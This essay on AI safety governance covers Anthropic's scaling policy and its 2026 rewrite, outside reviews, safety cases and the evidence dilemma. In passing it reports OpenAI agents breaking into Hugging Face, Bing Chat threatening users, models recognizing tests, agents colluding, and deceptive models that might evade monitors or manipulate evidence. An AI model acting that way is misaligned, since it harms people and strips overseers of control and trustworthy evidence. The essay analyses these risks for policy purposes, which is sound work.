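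A well-run test may still measure something other than what the threshold names. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. A score on a set of research problems measures neither. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on such problems for ten business days and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Someone who knew only that an independent group had tested the model could easily assume otherwise. The tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be very useful.

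### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy, the oldest of any company's, shows what happens when test results are supposed to trigger burdensome action. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models above a certain level of danger. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic didn't yet know what safeguards much more capable models would need. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act.

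The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the next level, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, recount that from the start Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

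That second version, from October 2024, also gave the company more discretion over testing. Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It had sensible reasons: fixed tests could miss new dangers, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company also doubled the maximum time between full evaluations to six months, after finding that a three-month schedule led to rushed work, and admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late. Each change to the policy made it harder for outsiders to determine whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

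In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons, and they include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer show that its models were below the capability threshold, though it had not established that they had crossed it. This is the best evidence that a voluntary threshold can work, because the protections were expensive and Anthropic says its policy made it develop them.

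The same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the classifiers than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it came due. Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

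In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that had long gone unnoticed. ai.rud.is reports that the company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A developer can activate the right safeguard on time and still leave people unprotected if it doesn't keep checking that the safeguard works.

### The rewrite of February 2026

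By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble applying two of its most important thresholds. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. For automated research, Anthropic decided on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

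Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it moved stronger security, good enough to stop theft by hostile states, to its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that unclear thresholds made a weak case for other companies and governments to act, and that one company might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone. RAND had judged that its highest security level was not currently achievable and would probably require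 help from the national security community.

Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pay for very costly safeguards or even pause. This incentive is more dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, since people who would rather not stop can conclude, without lying, that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Removing the pause requirement gives the company less reason to understate the risk, but it also means that less happens when the company reports the risk honestly.

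The argument from competition is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead. It gave up the commitment before finding out how much a pause would have set it back or whether any rival would have paused too. The old exception already allowed it to go ahead if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined that exception more precisely.

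Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are as good. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are doing in secret, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either promise applies.

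### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's policy change at first but became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that publishing a report that the risk is too high, and then releasing the model anyway, would alarm people less than a pause would. But they had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

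They also valued Anthropic's additions. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are, including some that it uses only internally, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has promised to report on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, almost three months before the target date. A company can evidently meet some goals without threatening to pause, but this one cost much less than a pause and helped Anthropic sell its models safely.

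Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the old promises but should still face consequences for breaking them. People had relied on those promises when they decided whether to work for the company or support it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz concludes that only statements of intent remain. He extends the criticism to evaluators such as METR, because a test can't trigger a safeguard if the developer decides afterwards what the result requires.

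Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been one of the main advocates of if-then commitments, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky argues that a company doesn't know enough in advance to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had already come to regret some of its choices. He therefore prefers ambitious goals that the company can revise as it learns. This fits his earlier view that voluntary promises would eventually have to become law.

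His argument works better against detailed commitments than against commitments in general. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 which security controls a 2026 model would need, so a fixed list might have wasted effort, but it could have known who should decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Williams and Freund suggest it could still require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level, or guarantee a minimum budget for its safety goals. Promises like these don't depend on predicting the technology, and it would be easy to see if Anthropic broke one.

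### A threshold crossed by forecast

The first hard case under the new policy came in the autumn of 2026 and concerned automated AI research. Anthropic had clarified this threshold in April and revised it in July. Under the current wording, the threshold is met if models replace the company's whole research staff, or if Anthropic can "observe or expect" that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

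The policy gives a numerical example of what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power and on how hard the remaining problems are.

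In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The decision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold.

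Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). With the baseline in the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. Any measurement of AI progress is unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

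Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, took a firmer view of the published evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that the company's progress over the year to October 2026 had been about twice as fast as over the year before. METR's team also believed automation was the main reason the faster pace had continued.

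On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, in a document for investors, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

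Acting on a forecast has an advantage because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards. If METR's suspicion about July 15 is right, almost four months passed before the company declared the threshold met. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months. But outsiders can't easily check forecasts, and Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

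The policy requires Anthropic to respond with ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and comprehensive records of its AI development for other AI systems to search for signs of trouble. It doesn't list a pause, though the conditional promise about having a clear lead could require a delay. Outside review is less certain, because it becomes compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had declared that it met the threshold without naming any model that did.

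On November 30, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposed a general halt to AI development, but argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

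The pause shows that a company can stop without a binding commitment to do so. It also weakens the claim that commercial pressure makes stopping impossible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading doesn't show what a long pause would cost. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. After less than a week, it is too early to tell whether this pause qualifies, and Anthropic can end it at any time. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

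### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by what they demand, encourage, discourage or allow. They found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in a large catalogue of AI dangers, and that it allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practices.

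OpenAI applied that 2025 framework to Astra in September 2026, though it was already rewriting the document. The 2025 wording supports the study's conclusion about guarantees. The framework requires safeguards at the High and Critical levels, but an internal advisory group only advises on whether they are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

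OpenAI's precautions for Astra show that safeguards can be in place without a guarantee. The study analyzed the text and did not measure what the company did. Its finding is most useful for predicting what could happen when safeguards become much more expensive, because the people who would bear the commercial cost of a halt also decide whether it is necessary.

### Safety margins and early activation

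A developer can allow for error by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy used a margin of six times effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. If tests showed no dangerous ability, the company was supposed to be confident that a model trained with up to six times as much effective compute would also be safe. In 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how much better future models would do.

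A fixed margin also gives a developer less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example from the current policy, a developer uses up a sixfold margin in about ten months. If the pace doubles, the same margin lasts about five months. A developer that needs eight months to build a safeguard would finish in time at the original pace but not at the faster one. It would be better to set the margin in months, based on how long the safeguard takes to build, and to revise the trigger as progress speeds up.

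Early activation deals with the zone of ambiguity directly. The developer adds the safeguard once it can no longer show that the model lacks the ability. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that the model has the ability and what the safeguard costs:

break-even probability = cost of the safeguard ÷ harm it would prevent if the model has the ability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. Filters costing $20 million are worth adding if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 2%. A pause costing $600 million is worth it only if that chance exceeds 60%. This helps explain why Anthropic could activate ASL-3 on ambiguous evidence but found the same ambiguity a serious obstacle to stronger measures. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the pause would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.6%.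 A company that pays the full cost of the pause but would suffer only part of the harm has a reason to demand stronger evidence than the public would.

Activating safeguards early also has a political drawback. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A possible danger is less persuasive than a demonstrated one, even when the right precaution is the same.

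### Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the developer to explain why the tests are relevant, which a clean test record alone does not do. In its August report, Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims of their own, into eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. A critic can dispute one claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

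The structure can also make an argument look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims that testers missed, and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the combined risk is 1%. But a model clever enough to deceive the testers may be clever enough to evade the monitors. If it always could, the risk would be 5%, though both estimates might still be correct on average. Anthropic's policy acknowledges a similar problem once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, because a deceptive model could manipulate the evidence.

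A safety case therefore needs readers with the knowledge and freedom to reject it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this kind of review, covering Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, though that conclusion could still have been correct.

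An assessor's contribution depends on the terms of the review. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, readers of a review published on those terms have to trust that the company would have allowed a harsher one.

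By the autumn, METR had much deeper access and the right to disclose that redactions had been made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers accelerate their own work. That danger is real and will grow as the evidence becomes more alarming, since proof that a method speeds up AI research would be valuable to every competitor. Giving a government body confidential access could help, because officials could check the evidence without publishing it.

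Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for its compulsory reviews. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, see nearly everything, and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But reviews are compulsory only in narrow circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, can also request one. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Amodei has since promised embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could watch a model approach a threshold instead of reading about it months later.

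Better access would make it harder for a developer to misjudge a threshold or conceal that it had crossed one, but it would not determine who decides what happens next. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they can continue even if an outside reviewer disagrees.

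## Whether rules based on present tests neglect long-term risks

Some critics of capability thresholds doubt that testers will always find a dangerous ability before someone uses it to do great damage. They accept that tests can guide rules about moderate dangers, but they expect a government that relies on tests to be unprepared for the worst ones.

### Three reasons not to wait

Some harms are permanent, so the first clear demonstration of a danger may be the harm itself. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules before the next one. After an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be nobody able to apply the lesson. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers, lists an irreversible loss of human control among the possible outcomes.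 An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that lawmakers who wait for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe will act too late.

The argument that some harms are irreversible is strongest against rules that take effect only after an accident. If a laboratory test triggers the rule, the risk of permanent harm is a reason to set the threshold low and leave a wide margin for error. It is a reason to abandon thresholds only if no test could reveal a dangerous ability in time.

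Capabilities can also grow faster than governments make rules. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors observed that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. The Transformer essay imagines legislation taking 24 months after a model crosses a threshold. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that trend continues, which it may not, task length would double between 3.4 and 6 times in 24 months. A legislature that began work when models could manage a one-hour task would then finish when they could manage tasks of 11 to 64 hours, though a long task isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

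The most radical argument is that some dangers will appear only in systems too capable to test safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute that has long warned about AI, argue that developers can test safety methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, because a failure would leave no second attempt. They want an international ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Bengio and Hinton among many others, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

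The argument that rules based on present tests neglect long-term risks depends on how much weak systems reveal about strong ones. Engineers often learn about a large structure from a small model of it, and AI developers might do the same. This method fails if a system behaves differently because it is more capable, for example because it can recognize a test or has a realistic chance of escape. Models already recognize many tests, which gives the argument some support. But researchers learned this from present models, so studying weaker systems can at least show which problems to expect.

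Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Someone worried only about speed can write thresholds in advance, and someone worried about permanent harm can add wide margins. Only the argument about untestable systems leads directly to banning a system before anyone has tested it, as some recent bills would.

### The evidence dilemma

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before there is good evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is unusually hard for AI because capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. It is worst for the risks that scientists understand least, which are also the ones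 with the largest possible harms.

The UN panel describes the same dilemma and puts more stress on the danger of acting too late. It gives several reasons why measurement lags behind AI. Models can memorize test answers or recognize when they are being tested. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. AI agents can also interact with each other, and a test of one agent can't show whether a group would collude.

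The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It lists three ways to get evidence sooner:

- building tests in which models carry out tasks in changing environments, so that they can't rely on memorized answers
- examining models' internal workings for signs of hidden dangerous behavior
- tracking what systems do after release, through usage data and incident reports.

These methods would shorten the delay, but the new tests are expensive, outsiders need deep access to examine a closed model, and developers can't monitor a model that anyone can download. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was not bound by that mandate and told governments "do not wait" when he introduced the panel's findings (UN News, 2026).

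Assessments of loss-of-control risk can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, the UN panel found that three conditions researchers had long warned about had been present in that breach: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it (UN, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

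The two findings are closer than they seem, because they use different definitions of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mean a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the agents at Hugging Face. The panel means that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The two bodies aren't entirely independent, since Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

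### Why some of the evidence is missing

In 2024, several politicians and researchers called for "evidence-based AI policy". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that nobody should expect the existing evidence to give a fair picture of the risks.

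Companies disclose information selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers can easily check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but it is harder to measure subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with different people, which persist in models trained to avoid such statements. Tests designed to measure harmlessness often turn out to measure a model's general ability.

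The people who produce the evidence have interests and blind spots too. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that appeals to technical performance were far more common than appeals to users' rights or ethical principles. They also criticize a 2024 article by 17 researchers that called for science-based AI policy. Five of the 17, including Fei-Fei Li, had industry affiliations that the article didn't list. A later version acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't say what those affiliations were.

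These points show that the evidence is skewed, but not that it always understates the danger. A company may want to hide an embarrassing failure, but a frightening test result can also advertise how powerful its model is. Safety researchers also have reasons to publish alarming findings, which attract attention and funding. A policymaker should therefore ask who had a reason to look for a particular result and who could have suppressed it.

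Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Both statements resemble parts of the letter against SB 1047. S. J. Green, who had directed research at British American Tobacco and helped it play down the dangers of smoking, later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

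The comparison is good evidence about motives but weaker evidence about AI. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. But much of the evidence about a future loss of control over AI is missing. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and their critics could compile a list of false alarms.

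Ozone depletion is probably a closer precedent. Scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look for it. If governments had refused to fund research until someone had shown damage, scientists would have taken longer to find it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, much as a law can require nutrition labels on food without banning any ingredient. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process rules.

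| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | 1. Government institutes that study risks, evaluate systems and recommend good practice |
| Documentation by developers | 2. Registration of frontier models<br>3. Basic facts about each model, including its scale, intended uses and intended behavior<br>4. Internal risk assessments<br>5. Risk assessments by independent outsiders<br>6. Plans for reducing risks to society<br>7. Reports on use and effects after release<br>8. A general account of security measures<br>9. Records of computing resources<br>10. Procedures for shutting a system down |
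| Accountability | 11. Full access to the documents for authorities, and redacted access for the public<br>12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Tracing and reporting problems | 13. Labels on AI-generated content<br>14. Protection for whistleblowers<br>15. Prompt reporting of serious incidents |

Developers would owe most of these duties whatever their models scored on tests, so the list is mostly principle-based rules. But its purpose is to produce the evidence that capability-grounded rules need. Casper and colleagues accept compute thresholds for such duties because if a threshold covers a harmless model, its developer only does some unnecessary paperwork. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute.

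Companies have a reason to resist documenting risks, because lawyers can use the documents against them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing possible dangers in emails. If every developer must document its risks, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage for doing so, and courts can see whose precautions fell below the usual standard. Two obvious objections are that the paperwork will be a burden and that it will lead to stricter rules later. To the first, Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. As for the second, evidence is supposed to influence policy, including by persuading lawmakers to adopt stricter rules.

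A duty to disclose dangers can still backfire if it gives developers a reason to look less hard for them. The independent assessments in the fifth goal are therefore probably more important than developers' reports about themselves. A government could also meet all 15 goals, learn that a model was extremely dangerous and have no power to delay it.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A simple model shows what a government has to believe in order to wait. Suppose a rule costs *C*, and adopting it now would prevent a harm of size *H*. If the government waits, there is a chance *p* that the harm occurs before the rule is adopted, and a chance *q* that the rule proves necessary and the government has to pay for it anyway.

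cost of acting now = C

expected cost of waiting = pH + qC

Waiting is better only if pH + qC is less than C, which rearranges to:

pH < (1 − q)C

The left side is the expected harm from the delay, and the right side is the expected saving, which is the cost of the rule multiplied by the chance that the rule turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule costs $10 billion, the harm would cost $1 trillion, and the chance that the rule proves necessary is 50%. Waiting saves $5 billion on average, so it is better only if the chance of the harm occurring while the government waits is below 0.5%. If that chance is 0.2%, waiting costs $7 billion on average, which is less than the $10 billion cost of acting now, so the government should wait. If it is 1%, waiting costs $15 billion on average, and the government should act.

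Few rules would prevent all of a harm. If a rule prevents only a share *r* of it, the condition becomes rpH < (1 − q)C. The next table, also with invented numbers, compares three measures against the same $1 trillion harm, with *q* still at 50%.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the harm it prevents | Waiting is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | $100 million | 2% | 0.25% |
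| Stronger security and safeguards | $10 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Long halt to frontier development | $500 billion | 90% | About 28% |

A person who put the chance of disaster at 2% would adopt the first two measures now and wait on the halt, while someone who put it at 40% would want all three. The reporting rule prevents very little, but it is worth adopting even if the chance of disaster is low because it imposes so little burden. Justifying the halt requires a confident estimate of that chance, which nobody has.

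The model assumes that waiting will reveal whether the rule is needed, but it may not. Suppose the $10 billion rule costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and the government learns nothing by waiting a year. Waiting then saves only that year's $1 billion, and the government faces the same choice again. The largest chance of harm at which waiting makes sense falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. This strengthens the case for early action against dangers that appear only in systems too capable to test, because more time won't by itself produce a test.

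Waiting may also make a rule better or worse. Lawmakers who know more might design one that costs $4 billion instead of $10 billion, which would raise the limit on *p* from 0.5% to 0.8%. But a developer may publish an AI model's weights in the meantime, and no later rule can recall them. The calculation also omits any harm the rule itself might do, such as denying defenders a tool they need.

The hardest omission to address concerns the size of *H*. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, the $10 billion rule in the first example is worth adopting if the chance of the catastrophe is at least 1 in 200,000. Anyone who could make a tiny risk of extinction sound plausible could then justify almost any rule. An opponent could answer that the rule creates an equally tiny risk of extinction, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the lead, and the calculation would no longer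 favor either side.

### Writing the rule before the ability exists

The usual reply to the argument from speed is that lawmakers can write if-then rules ahead of time, as Karnofsky proposed. The Transformer essay notes that the 17 researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticize had asked for something similar, a blueprint that matches possible conditions with policy responses. It treats willingness to name such triggers as a test of sincerity, because a person who asks for evidence but won't specify what would be enough may simply oppose regulation.

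Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors also accept this solution. They recommended requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Some of the best-known critics of waiting for evidence therefore support capability-grounded rules, provided governments adopt them early enough.

The Transformer essay distinguishes three versions: voluntary promises by companies, a legal requirement that companies write and keep their own commitments, and commitments written by governments. It favors the second, because companies under competitive pressure may ignore promises that nobody enforces, and officials don't yet know enough to fix the details in law. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause supports the worry about voluntary promises. It also reveals a weakness in the second version, because if the law lets a company revise its own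 commitments, the company can remove the part that would have stopped it and still comply fully.

A rule written in advance removes the legislative delay, but developers still need time to build the safeguards, and testers still need a test that works. If no test can detect the danger, the rule's condition is never met, however early it was written. Lawmakers would then have to choose a different trigger, such as the size of a training run or a developer's failure to show that its system is safe.

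### Resilience as an alternative to prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argued that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people do) aren't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. They developed an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

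Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but it has large effects only after companies turn it into products and people and organizations change how they work. Each step takes time, which gives institutions a chance to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic measures.

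Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself and use resilience as their main approach to catastrophic risk. A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience measures include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The likely problems would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and reserving powerful AI for a few approved companies could worsen them.

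A government that waits because it refuses to estimate a probability is still acting as if the risk were small enough to tolerate. The calculation above can still help someone who distrusts forecasts, because it shows how large the risk would have to be to justify a given measure. In the example, that threshold is a fraction of a percent for incident reports and more than 25 percent for a long halt. The objection that the numbers are unreliable is very persuasive in the case of a long halt.

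Resilience has benefits even if the feared AI system never arrives. A hospital that can work without its computer network is also safer from ordinary criminals. If a $10 billion resilience program brought $9 billion of other benefits, its net cost would be $1 billion. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, the program would be worth starting once the risk reached 0.05%, instead of 0.5%.

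Resilience is less helpful against the harms that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, because people can recover from a shock only if they survive it and keep enough control over their institutions. To address loss of control, resilience would have to include the ability to detect and shut down an AI system that was trying to avoid detection and shutdown. That would require access to developers' systems and records, and therefore several of the duties on Casper and colleagues' list. The two camps disagree about superintelligence but could support many of the same evidence-gathering laws.

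Narayanan and Kapoor have found it harder to agree with their opponents on the larger picture. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why there is little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The two views differ on how the world works, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

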